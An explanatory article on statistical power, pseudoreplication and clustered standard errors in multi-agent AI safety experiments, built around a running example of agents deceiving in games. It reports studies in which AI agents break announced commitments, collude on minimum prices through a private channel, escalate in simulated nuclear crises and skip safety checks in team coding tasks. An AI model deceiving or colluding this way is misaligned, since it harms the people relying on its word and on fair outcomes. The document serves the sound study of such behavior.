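# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in multi-agent AI safety experiments

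## What multi-agent safety experiments measure, and the statistics they need

In a multi-agent safety experiment, researchers place several AI agents in a shared environment, let them act over repeated turns, and record whether anything unsafe results. Each agent is a large language model (a system trained to produce text, such as Claude or GPT) connected to software that turns its output into actions, such as sending a message, setting a price or editing a file. The environment may be a simple economic game, a simulated market or nuclear crisis, or a code repository. Researchers look for outcomes such as deception, collusion, escalation and missed safety checks, where no agent in a team checks that what the team built is safe.

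Researchers test models in groups because a model can behave differently with other agents than it does alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same medical software task. With Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the teams' software scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety than the single agents' did. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the gap was about one point. These figures compare averages over roughly 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. The reliability of such averages depends more on the number of separate runs than on how much the agents write.

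### Kinds of experiment

Some experiments borrow their environments from game theory. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play social dilemmas, games in which a player can benefit by harming the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish and sharing its cost with the others. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted. An action that differed from the announcement counted as a broken commitment. GPT-5.2 broke its commitments 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3% of the time in another game, Weakest Link. However, a high rate does not always indicate harmful behavior. Llama-4-Maverick reached 98.4% in the Diner's Dilemma largely because its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one,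 which left the whole group better off.

In negotiations and wargames, the agents have opposed interests from the start. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has language models bargain with each other while another model with complete information judges how honest and how credulous each one is. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through a simulated crisis. Each turn, a model declared an intention and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action's position on the ladder measures escalation, and the gap between the declared intention and the action measures deception. Market experiments test whether sellers that ought to compete collude instead. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with a private channel had explicitly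 agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

Other experiments give the agents a work task. Srinivasan and colleagues had teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught among 100 test patients. A separate model also read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tried out the assembled program.

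These outcomes are measured on different units. A broken commitment is recorded for one agent in one round, while the sepsis score is recorded for the whole team, which delivers a single program however many messages its members exchange. Researchers therefore have to specify the unit before they can count the observations in an experiment.

### The levels of the data

The records of a multi-agent experiment are nested at several levels. The table shows these levels, using the experiment by Shi and colleagues as an example.

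| Level | Meaning | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One recorded step by one agent | A plan, an announcement or a final choice |
| Turn | One round of actions | 10 per game |
| Agent | One copy of a model, with its own role and memory | 5 per game |
| Game | One complete play, from a fresh start to its end | 20 per condition |
| Run | A game, or a series of games linked by memory that the agents carry over | Same as a game |
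| Scenario | The story, task or set of parameters in which a game takes place | 6, such as the Diner's Dilemma |
| Model | The language model behind the agents | 3, alone or mixed |

Papers use different words for these levels. Shi and colleagues call the table's "game" a "trial", Srinivasan and colleagues call it a "run", and several other papers use "episode".

The number of observations grows quickly at the lower levels. Shi and colleagues ran 20 games in each of 126 conditions, with five agents playing ten rounds per game, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds. But each condition's 1,000 agent-rounds come from only 20 games. Payne's tournament produced 329 turns and about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning from 21 games. One of his most striking findings is that a deadline overturns the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline,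 and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. With six games, this pattern is only suggestive, and, as Payne notes, the deadlines came with particular crisis stories, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

A study can run thousands of games and still have few in each cell, meaning each combination of model, condition and environment for which it reports a result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations with nine models, but in its test of bargaining with no penalty for delay, each model negotiated only 15 times in each of the four conditions.

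A run is usually a single game, unless agents carry something over from one game to the next. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a version of the party game Werewolf with an added role that rewards deceiving the others, each model keeps a file of lessons from its own play across games. The tenth game may then depend on the first nine, so all ten form one run.

Scenarios and models are the top level of the design, and they are usually crossed, meaning that each model plays each scenario. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users and compete for a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. They wrote 77 scenarios, tested up to five models, and by default ran 20 games per scenario for each way of organising the agents. Their confidence intervals apply to those 77 scenarios, and running more games in them would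 not show whether a new scenario would give the same result.

### A running example

Suppose researchers want to know whether a group chat makes agents more deceptive. They run ten games in each of two conditions, or arms, one with the chat and one without. Every game uses the same scenario and eight copies of one model, which remember nothing from earlier games. In both arms, the agents publicly state each turn what they are about to do, and then act. The researchers score an agent as deceiving if its action differs from its statement at least once in the game.

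The experiment yields 160 agent records (2 arms × 10 games × 8 agents) but only 20 games. If 32 of the 80 agents without the chat deceive (40%) and 48 of the 80 with the chat do (60%), the difference is 20 percentage points.

### The basic statistical terms

The standard tools below help researchers judge whether a difference of that size would turn up again if they repeated the whole experiment. The figures are our own calculations from the example. For now, they treat all 160 records as independent, as ordinary statistical software would if given only the list of agents.

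The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount it would vary between repetitions of the experiment. For a yes-or-no score, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of independent observations. Each arm of the example has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/80), about 5.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two separate arms is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 7.7 points.

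A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time, provided its assumptions hold. The usual calculation is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example, the interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 35 points. The 95% describes the method rather than any one interval, so it doesn't mean that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between 5 and 35 points.

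The p-value, about 0.01 here, is the probability of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed, if the chat had no effect and every other assumption of the calculation were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests the entire set of assumptions, so a small one may mean that the effect is real or that some other assumption is wrong. One assumption in this example is that eight agents in the same game provide as much information as eight agents in eight different games.

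By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. If the test's assumptions hold, this threshold produces false positives in 5% of tests where there is no effect. The share of significant results that are false also depends on how many of the tested effects are real, so it is not necessarily 5%.

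A false negative is a failure to detect a real effect, and power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If the chat truly raised deception from 40% to 60%, an experiment with 80 independent agents per arm would have a power of about 73%, and so a false negative rate of about 27%. Many studies aim for 80% power, but Greenland and colleagues point out that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, the chance that both find it significant is only 64%. The chance that exactly one does is 32%, and the two studies would then appear to contradict each other when they don't.

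*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misinterpretations of these terms are widespread and persistent, even among people with advanced statistical training.

### Three problems

Agents in one game read the same messages and react to one another's moves, so their records are correlated. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), groups of eight copies of a model talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then shifted more than those of matched agents that had not interacted. Agents that spent the same effort writing alone showed part of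 the same shift. The paper counts each group of eight as one observation.

If deception in the running example were fully contagious, either every agent in a game would deceive or none would. The 48 deceiving agents in the arm with the chat would then be all the agents in six games, and the 32 in the other arm would be all the agents in four. The totals and the calculated p-value of 0.01 would be the same, but the researchers would have seen deception in six games out of ten against four out of ten, a difference few people would find remarkable. Treating the 160 records as independent when they are not is called pseudoreplication, and the variance of the estimate would exceed the calculated one by a factor called the design effect. Real games presumably fall somewhere between full contagion and none, and the totals of 32 and 48 are not enough to determine where.

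Counting games instead of agents leaves ten observations per arm. If all eight agents in one game switch from honest to deceiving, the deception rate for the whole arm rises by ten percentage points. The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors also assumes many more independent observations than ten. Games are few largely because they take so long to run. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports 100 pricing games across ten conditions, an average of ten each, as in the example. Each game runs for 1,000 periods and takes about 48 to 72 hours. Larger samples are possible where games are shorter. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour games for each model in a test of escalation, in which three agents had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages. With ten games per arm, an experiment can easily miss a real and serious effect, and in safety research readers may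 mistake that false negative for evidence of safety.

The example has one model and one outcome, but published studies tend to have several of each. On the sepsis task alone, Srinivasan and colleagues tried 12 changes to the basic team on five models and looked at both the average safety score and the score in the worst tenth of games. That makes 120 comparisons in which a change could appear to help by chance. Suppose the researchers in the example repeat their experiment with five models and score four outcomes (deception, collusion, escalation and missed safety checks), which gives 20 comparisons between the arms. Even if the chat has no effect, they should still expect one significant result on average unless they correct for multiple comparisons. Its p-value would look like any other, so if a paper left out the other 19 comparisons, readers could not tell that the result arose by chance.

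## Which observations count as independent

Two observations are independent if learning the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the other. Suppose each agent in the running example's arm without the group chat deceives with a probability of 40%. If two agents in the same game behave independently, both deceive in 16% of games (0.4 × 0.4). If deception is so contagious that they always act alike, both deceive in 40% of games, and the second agent's record adds no information. The independent unit is the smallest part of the data whose outcome does not depend on the other parts. A standard error should be based on the number of these units, not the number of records.

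### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists counted dependent records as independent long before AI researchers did. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) named this error pseudoreplication and found it in 27% of 176 field studies, and in 48% of those that used significance tests. The error persists in more recent research. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) checked 200 studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Only 22% clearly used the right sample size, 46% did not, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

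One of Hurlbert's examples shows how the error produces false positives. One half of a field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. Researchers spray one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then count the beetles in sample squares in both halves. With three samples per half, a test at the 5% threshold gives a false positive 6% of the time. With 30 samples the rate is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%. Larger samples make the test better at detecting the difference between the halves, which existed before anyone sprayed. If the researchers instead spray randomly chosen plots all over the field, the rate stays at 5% however many plots they use. A multi-agent experiment with one game per arm has the same flaw. Any two games differ somewhat by chance, and with enough agents in each, that difference becomes statistically significant.

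Hurlbert distinguished three common forms of pseudoreplication, and each could occur in the running example. Researchers could run one large game per arm and count each agent as a replicate (simple pseudoreplication). They could count successive turns of a game as separate replicates (temporal pseudoreplication). Or they could run ten games per arm, as in the example, but pool the 80 agents and ignore which game each came from. Hurlbert called this last form "sacrificial" because the researchers have information about the variation between games and discard it. It is the easiest form to repair, since researchers only need to reanalyze the same data.

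Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends finding the level at which a computer experiment draws new conditions. A million packets sent through one network in one simulation run are a million observations of a single unit. In most multi-agent experiments, the level at which conditions are drawn anew is the game.

### Correlation and interference

Agents in the same game can be correlated, meaning their outcomes tend to go together. They can also interfere with each other, meaning one agent's behavior changes another's outcome. Correlation and interference can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

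If each game draws its stakes at random and high stakes tempt every agent to deceive, the agents' records will be correlated even if they never exchange a message. An agent can also influence the others without creating any correlation. For example, one agent might be instructed to propose lying at the start of every game, which raises each other agent's probability of deceiving from 40% to 60%. If those agents then decide privately, their records are no more alike within a game than between games, because the instructed agent does the same thing every time.

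Correlation affects how uncertain an estimate is, whereas interference can change what the estimate means. Suppose 60% of agents deceive in games where no agent is warned against lying, and 30% deceive in games where every agent is warned. A researcher warns half of the agents in each game. 40% of the warned agents deceive, and 50% of the unwarned agents do, down from 60% because they have read the warned agents' honest messages. Comparing the two groups within games gives an effect of 10 percentage points, although warning everyone would lower deception by 30. Running more games would make the 10-point estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30.

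A treatment effect is usually defined by comparing a unit's outcome with and without the treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that this definition requires that a unit's outcome not depend on the treatments other units receive. This requirement is one of the two parts of what the statistician Donald Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption. Without it, an unwarned agent's outcome has no single value, because it depends on which other agents were warned.

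A weaker assumption, partial interference, allows units to affect each other within a group but not across groups. According to *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026), this assumption is plausible when the groups are well separated. Games that start afresh and share no messages or memory usually meet that condition. Under partial interference, the effective sample size is the number of groups, according to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014).

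### The argument for counting each game once

The argument that an interacting group is one observation has four premises:

1. The usual standard errors and p-values are valid only for independent observations.
2. The researchers apply each condition to whole games, and their conclusion is about games of that kind.
3. Separate games are independent of each other.
4. Agents in the same game are not.

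If all four are true, the running example has 20 observations.

The agents' individual records are still useful, even though the premise about the usual formulas is correct. Cluster-robust standard errors, for example, use every record and allow for dependence within games. Hurlbert also points out that taking more samples from each unit makes an experiment more sensitive by measuring each unit more precisely, although it doesn't add units. Both Hurlbert and Lazic et al. recommend the simplest valid analysis, which reduces each unit to one number. In the running example, that number is the share of agents who deceived in a game, and the test compares ten such shares with ten others. A game with eight agents therefore counts once, but it gives a more precise share than a game with two, unless the agents are perfectly correlated.

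*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers can randomly assign to a different treatment. In the running example this is the game, because the chat is either on or off for all eight agents. Lazic and colleagues set three conditions for an entity to count toward the sample size. Researchers must assign it to a treatment independently of the others, apply the treatment to it independently, and keep it from influencing the others. The agents in the example fail all three, so their influence on each other is only one of the reasons to count games instead of agents.

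Assigning subjects to conditions in batches does little harm if the members of a batch have nothing in common. Mice from one litter share a mother, but eight fresh copies of a model that each answer one question alone share no history, so labelling them as one batch does not make their answers depend on each other. Batching matters most when agents share something that varies from game to game.

Separate games can fail to be independent in several ways. One is a lack of randomness. Zheng and colleagues asked agents to divide a budget at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. In the condition with no instructions and no conversation, all three runs gave identical answers. These runs amount to one observation, and more copies would add no information.

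Shared equipment is another source of dependence. In one design that Hurlbert criticizes, all the aquariums that receive a treatment share a heating system, so a single breakdown can look like an effect of the treatment. A change to a language model during an experiment can cause the same problem. Zheng and colleagues report that in one of their comparisons, the runs with conversation used one DeepSeek model name and the runs without conversation used another. Any difference between the two versions would look like an effect of conversation. Krishnamachari recommends shuffling the order of trials from different conditions, so that a change over time does not affect only one condition.

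Games between copies of the same model can start out alike and still diverge, so the similarity of the copies does not justify running only one game per arm. Ecologists made a similar argument for using carefully matched aquariums, which Hurlbert called a "red herring". The number of games an experiment needs depends on how much their outcomes vary. For language models, that variation comes largely from random choices in early messages, which later messages build on.

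### What conversation does to copies of one model

Zheng and colleagues designed their questionnaire experiment to test whether an agent's behavior depends on that of other agents in the same game. In each run, eight copies of Qwen3-122B, an open-weight model, acted as a committee dividing a budget among five areas. The budget was a $10 million community grant in one scenario, Greenfield, and $5 million to help a company adapt to AI in the other, Riverton. Half of the copies received a private brief favoring one set of priorities, and half received a different brief.

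In the conversation condition, the copies spent the 30 rounds talking only with others who had the same brief. In the silent condition, they received the briefs and never talked. There were eight runs with conversation and five without in each scenario. Before and after, every copy filled in the personality questionnaire. Its ten questions score five traits from 1 to 5, and a copy's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores:

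drift = |change in trait 1| + … + |change in trait 5|

The researchers averaged this over the eight copies to get one number per run.

The silent copies drifted by 0.76 units in Greenfield and 0.71 in Riverton because they answered the questionnaire with some randomness. Conversation raised drift by 0.917 and 0.912 units, respectively, or about 0.18 points per trait. The p-values, 0.0008 and 0.0039, come from exact permutation tests, which compare the observed difference with the differences under every possible reassignment of the arm labels to runs. When the researchers gave the saved copies the questionnaire again at temperature zero, the differences were larger, at 1.227 and 1.094.

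How much of this drift comes from the other agents is less clear. In another condition, each copy wrote about the budget alone, with as many calls to the model as in the conversation condition. Solo writing raised drift by 0.688 and 0.713 units over the silent condition, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. The differences between conversation and solo writing, 0.230 and 0.200, were not significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The experiment shows that a long history changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, but it only suggests that talking to others changes them more than solo writing does.

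A difference in average drift also does not show that copies in the same run drift alike, because conversation could push each copy away from its starting point in a different direction. How alike they are is a separate quantity, the intraclass correlation. The copies' descriptions of their views on the budget give more direct evidence of dependence. From round 5 to round 30, the wording of copies that talked with each other became more similar, relative to copies in the other half of the committee, but this did not happen in the solo condition. Zheng and colleagues caution that part of this convergence is vocabulary picked up in conversation.

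The effect also varies between models. In tests with the same numbers of runs, conversation significantly increased drift in both scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini, in one scenario for Llama-4-Scout, and in neither for GPT-4.1-mini. A fifth model, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered the questionnaire almost at random, so its results are weak evidence for or against an effect.

Zheng and colleagues analyzed their data first by agent and later by run, and published both sets of results. The table shows three comparisons for the main model, with Greenfield first and Riverton second in each cell. The estimated differences are the same in both analyses because every run has eight agents.

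| Comparison | Runs | Difference in drift | p-value, counting agents | p-value, counting runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and briefs against briefs alone | 8 and 5 | 0.917; 0.912 | below 0.0000001; below 0.000001 | 0.0008; 0.0039 |
| Conversation and briefs against neither (the total contrast) | 8 and 3 | 0.492; 0.646 | 0.007; 0.002 | 0.030; 0.055 |
| The total contrast, with a memory component switched off | 3 and 3 | 1.708; 0.958 | 0.00000006; 0.002 | 0.10; 0.10 |

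For the total contrast in Riverton, the choice of unit decides whether the result is significant at the usual threshold. The gap between the columns is widest with three runs against three, where the run-level test can't give a p-value below 0.10. A result of 0.10 there means that six runs are too few to establish the effect by this test, although testing the 48 agents individually appears to establish it beyond doubt. The effect may still be present. The gap doesn't measure how strongly the agents depend on each other, because an exact test on so few runs would be cautious even if the agents were independent. The run-level p-value is valid however strongly agents within a run depend on each other.

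The paper does not apply its own rule throughout. After the conversations, each copy predicted how one member of its own half and one member of the other half would divide the budget. In Greenfield, the average error was 4.18 percentage points for the copy's own half and 7.10 for the other half. In Riverton, the errors were 3.25 and 6.15. The reported p-values, 0.00000002 and 0.0000000006, come from treating 64 agents from eight runs as 64 independent observations. If the average error was lower for the copy's own half in all eight runs, a one-sided sign test on the run averages would give a p-value of 1/256, or about 0.004 (own calculation). Copies may well predict their own half more accurately, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

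Counting runs, as Zheng and colleagues did, is more cautious than counting each half of a committee, and it matches the level at which they switched conversation on or off. One could argue that it is too strict, because the two halves never talked to each other. If influence were the only criterion, each half could be a unit, which would double the sample size.

### Hard cases

Games without memory are the simplest case, but even they can be connected by the experiment's design. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play 10,000 separate prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. They multiplied all penalties by the same factor, which should not matter in game theory, but cooperation changed substantially. Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, depending on the factor. The games produced 200,000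 decisions, but the researchers counted each pair of agents as one observation. They had also requested the same random seeds (numbers that set the random choices) at all ten penalty levels, which could make the ten games sharing a seed similar. They therefore repeated the main tests with each set of ten games as one observation, and no conclusion changed.

If agents carry memory from one game to the next, as in the Werewolf experiment, the whole series of games counts as one independent observation. To learn whether models generally become more deceptive with experience, researchers need several series that each start with an empty file of lessons. They can reduce each series to one number, such as the change in deception from the first game to the last. If models with such files also play each other, the lessons spread, and all the models connected through play, directly or through other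 models, count as one observation. Experimental economists call the equivalent set of human subjects a matching group.

Researchers sometimes save a game partway through and continue it many times from that point. Fifty continuations are independent observations of what happens next from that saved state, but only one observation of how games reach such a state, because they all share the same past. If the researchers randomly add a warning to half of the continuations, they can validly test its effect in that situation, but not in general. A better design saves states from many separate games and continues each one both with and without the warning. Each saved game then contributes one difference, and differences between starting situations cannot bias the comparison. Similarly, the temperature-zero questionnaire that Zheng and colleagues gave to saved copies adds no new runs, and they describe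 it as a check on the existing ones.

A simulation of 10,000 agents may contain only one outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations whose members meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same one of two words. Almost all populations eventually settle on a single word. To make thousands of runs practical, the researchers stored a model's answer probabilities for every possible memory and sampled from them instead of calling the model each time. For GPT-4o and one pair of words, groups of three agents settled on the more successful word in 60% of runs, compared with 72% for ten agents, 98% for 100 and 100% for 1,000.

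One run can be enough to predict the result if the population is large, but researchers can't tell from that run whether the population is large enough. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When researchers can run only one simulation, it can still be worth reporting. Hurlbert praised experiments that treated whole lakes without replicates and presented the results without significance tests. That doesn't justify calculating a confidence interval from the posts of a single simulated society, because the interval doesn't show how a second society would have turned out.

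In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the second score adds no information. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 games against model B, with no draws, so their win rates differ by 20 percentage points. A test that treats the two win rates as independent samples of 100 gives a standard error of 6.9 points and a p-value of 0.004. But whenever A wins one more game, B wins one fewer, so chance moves the difference twice as much as it moves A's win rate. The correct standard error is 9.8 points, and the p-value is about 0.04 (own calculations). Ignoring this negative dependence makes the result look too certain, just as ignoring contagion does, even though contagion makes agents more alike. For the same reason, Claude's three wins and GPT-5.2's three losses without a deadline in Payne's crisis games are three observations, not six.

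For claims about single turns, such as "agents are more likely to lie just after another agent has lied", whether turns count as independent observations depends on how the researchers assign the conditions. Han and colleagues analyzed individual decisions, but because they set the penalty level for a whole game, they calculated standard errors that allow for correlation within each pair. If researchers instead randomize at every turn, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether an agent sees a warning, the turn can be the unit. Lazic and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which a monkey sees 100 happy or sad pictures in random order while researchers record one neuron. The 100 trials allow a valid test, but only for that neuron in that monkey. The design also requires that each picture's effect has faded before the next one appears. Agents can usually see the whole conversation,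 so a warning in turn 3 may still affect what they do in turn 10. To avoid this, researchers can present each situation to a fresh copy of the model, but then they are no longer studying a game in progress.

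## How dependence within games changes standard errors

When agents in the same game behave alike, each additional agent adds less information than an independent one would. The design effect measures this loss and depends on the number of agents per game, m, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike two agents from the same game are.

### The design effect

Give each agent a score of 1 if it deceives and 0 if it doesn't, and call the variance of these scores σ². The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A game with m agents has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ². Therefore:

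variance of a game's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the agents were independent, the variance would be mσ². The remaining factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Because separate games are independent, the same factor applies to an average over many games of equal size. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide the same precision.

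In the simplest model, each game has its own probability that an agent deceives, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between games. In the running example's arm without the group chat, 40% of agents deceive. If ρ is 0.1, the probability has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across games. Two agents in the same game would both deceive in 18.4% of games, compared with 16% if they were independent. This correlation is weak, but with eight agents per game the design effect is 1.7, so the arm's 80 records provide about as much information as 47 independent ones.

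The table shows what different values of ρ would do to the observed difference of 20 points between the arms (own calculations).

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size per arm | Standard error of the difference | p-value | False positive rate of a naive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 80 | 7.7 points | 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 47 | 10.1 points | 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 26 | 13.6 points | 0.14 | 27% |
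| 1 | 8.0 | 10 | 21.9 points | 0.36 | 49% |

A naive test treats all 160 records as independent and uses the 5% threshold. At ρ = 0.1, the true standard error is 1.3 times the naive one. A difference is significant under the naive test when it exceeds 1.96 naive standard errors, which is only 1.5 true standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference that large about 13% of the time.

Each agent added to a game increases the effective sample size by less than the one before. With k games, the effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, so ten games with a ρ of 0.1 never provide more information than 100 independent agents. The same limit applies to recording more rounds. If every pair of the 50 agent-rounds in one of Shi and colleagues' games had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9, and each condition's 1,000 agent-rounds would be equivalent to about 170 independent ones (own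 calculation).

### Negative correlation

The results of agents in the same game can also be less alike than those of agents in different games. Suppose eight agents compete for a contract that exactly one of them wins. The win rate is one in eight in every game, so the design effect is zero. The correlation between any two agents' results within a game is −1/7, the lowest value possible for eight agents.

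Less extreme competition can have a similar effect. If one successful lie makes further lies pointless, deception might have a ρ of −0.05. The design effect would then be 0.65, and 80 records would provide as much information as about 123 independent ones. A test that treats the records as independent would have a false positive rate of about 1.5% instead of 5% (own calculations) and would miss some real effects.

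This gain applies only to averages over whole games. If researchers compare agents within a game, negative correlation makes the comparison less precise.

### Treatments varied within a game

The design effect derived above applies when all agents in a game are in the same arm. For other designs, the correlation of the treatment matters as well as the correlation of the outcome. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, discuss a textbook formula that multiplies the two. For games of equal size, its exact form is:

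design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ × (correlation of the treatment within games)

If all agents in a game receive the same treatment assignment, the within-game correlation of treatment is 1, and the formula gives the earlier result. If researchers toss a separate coin for each agent, the correlation is about zero, so the naive standard error is about right. If they treat exactly four of the eight agents in every game, the correlation is −1/7 and the design effect is 1 − ρ, which is less than one when ρ is positive.

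Suppose researchers run 20 games, warn four agents in each against lying, and compare them with the other four. With a ρ of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, compared with 13.6 if they warn everyone in ten games and no one in the other ten (own calculation). Anything that raises deception throughout a game affects both groups and cancels out. In a two-player zero-sum game, ρ is −1 and the design effect is 2. This is why the naive standard error was too small for model A's 60 wins in 100 games against model B.

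The same principle helps when models attempt the same tasks. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 single agents on 84 game-programming tasks. The 95% intervals overlapped for all 78 pairs of models, but comparing each pair task by task distinguished the models in 34 pairs, because this removed the shared variation in task difficulty.

However, interference between warned and unwarned agents can bias a within-game comparison, and a smaller standard error doesn't remove that bias. The formula applies only when the treatment has the same effect in every game. If a warning works in cooperative games but backfires in hostile ones, researchers should calculate one difference per game and base the standard error on how much those differences vary.

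### Cluster-robust standard errors

Researchers rarely know ρ, but they can estimate a standard error without it. The cluster-robust standard error allows any pattern of correlation within a game and assumes none between games. For the average of one arm, the formula is:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over games of (sum of the game's residuals)²)

Here n is the number of records in the arm, and a residual is an agent's score minus the arm's average. To see how it works, suppose the ten games with the chat had 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 deceiving agents, and the ten without it had 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. These add up to the 48 and 32 deceiving agents of the running example. For the arm with the chat, the steps are:

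1. Subtract the arm's average of 0.6 from every score. A deceiving agent has a residual of 0.4 and an honest one −0.6.
2. Add the residuals within each game. The game with eight deceiving agents has a sum of 3.2, and the game with one has a sum of −3.8.
3. Square these ten sums and add them, which gives 47.6.
4. Take the square root and divide by 80. The standard error is 8.6 percentage points, compared with a naive one of 5.5.

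The other arm also has a standard error of 8.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is 12.2 points and the p-value is about 0.10 instead of 0.01 (own calculations).

Summing the residuals within each game before squaring accounts for the correlation between agents. If agents in a game are independent, positive and negative residuals tend to cancel, and the standard error is close to the naive one. If they all act alike, the residuals add up, and each game counts as a single observation. Miller writes the squared clustered standard error as the usual squared standard error plus the products of residuals for every pair in the same cluster, and describes it as a sliding scale between these two extremes.

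For a regression with several explanatory variables, Abadie and colleagues give the general version, known as the Liang–Zeger estimator:

variance = (X′X)⁻¹ × [sum over games of (X_g′e_g)(X_g′e_g)′] × (X′X)⁻¹

X is the table of explanatory variables, e is the list of residuals, and the subscript g marks the rows from one game. The steps are the same, except that each residual is first multiplied by the explanatory variables.

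The cluster bootstrap also accounts for dependence within games, but does so by simulation. It draws whole games at random with replacement, keeps all records from each drawn game together, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Several papers that followed Miller's use it for language models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides it in a software library. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asked models 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases, and resampled the 30 questions rather than the 180 paraphrases.

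A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the records within each drawn cluster. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated data in which each person wrote several texts, and found the hierarchical bootstrap more accurate when each person wrote a moderate number of texts but too conservative when each wrote only a few.

### Game averages and mixed models

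Reducing each game to the share of agents who deceived gives almost the same answer as the cluster-robust formula. In the example, the two sets of ten shares differ by 20 points on average, with a standard error of 12.9, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.14 (own calculation). The standard error is slightly larger than the cluster-robust one because the t-test divides by nine rather than ten when estimating each arm's variance. The t-test also uses a wider reference distribution to allow for the small number of games. Anglin's simulations support this second adjustment, because intervals for nested texts were accurate only with corrections to both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, which determine the distribution's width.

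A mixed model describes the source of the correlation explicitly:

score = average without the chat + effect of the chat + game's own deviation + agent's own deviation

The software estimates the variance of the games' deviations and the variance of the agents' deviations, and ρ is the games' share of the sum. When every game has the same number of agents, the treatment applies to whole games, and the estimate of ρ is positive, this kind of model gives a standard error of 12.9 points, the same as an analysis of the game averages.

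The methods differ more when games differ in size. Suppose no one deceives in a game with two agents and everyone does in a game with eight. The deception rate is 80% across agents but 50% when averaged across games. Game averages estimate the per-game rate, while a regression on individual records with cluster-robust errors estimates the per-agent rate. A mixed model gives the larger game a weight between the two. If game size is related to deception, researchers have to decide which rate they want to estimate before choosing a method.

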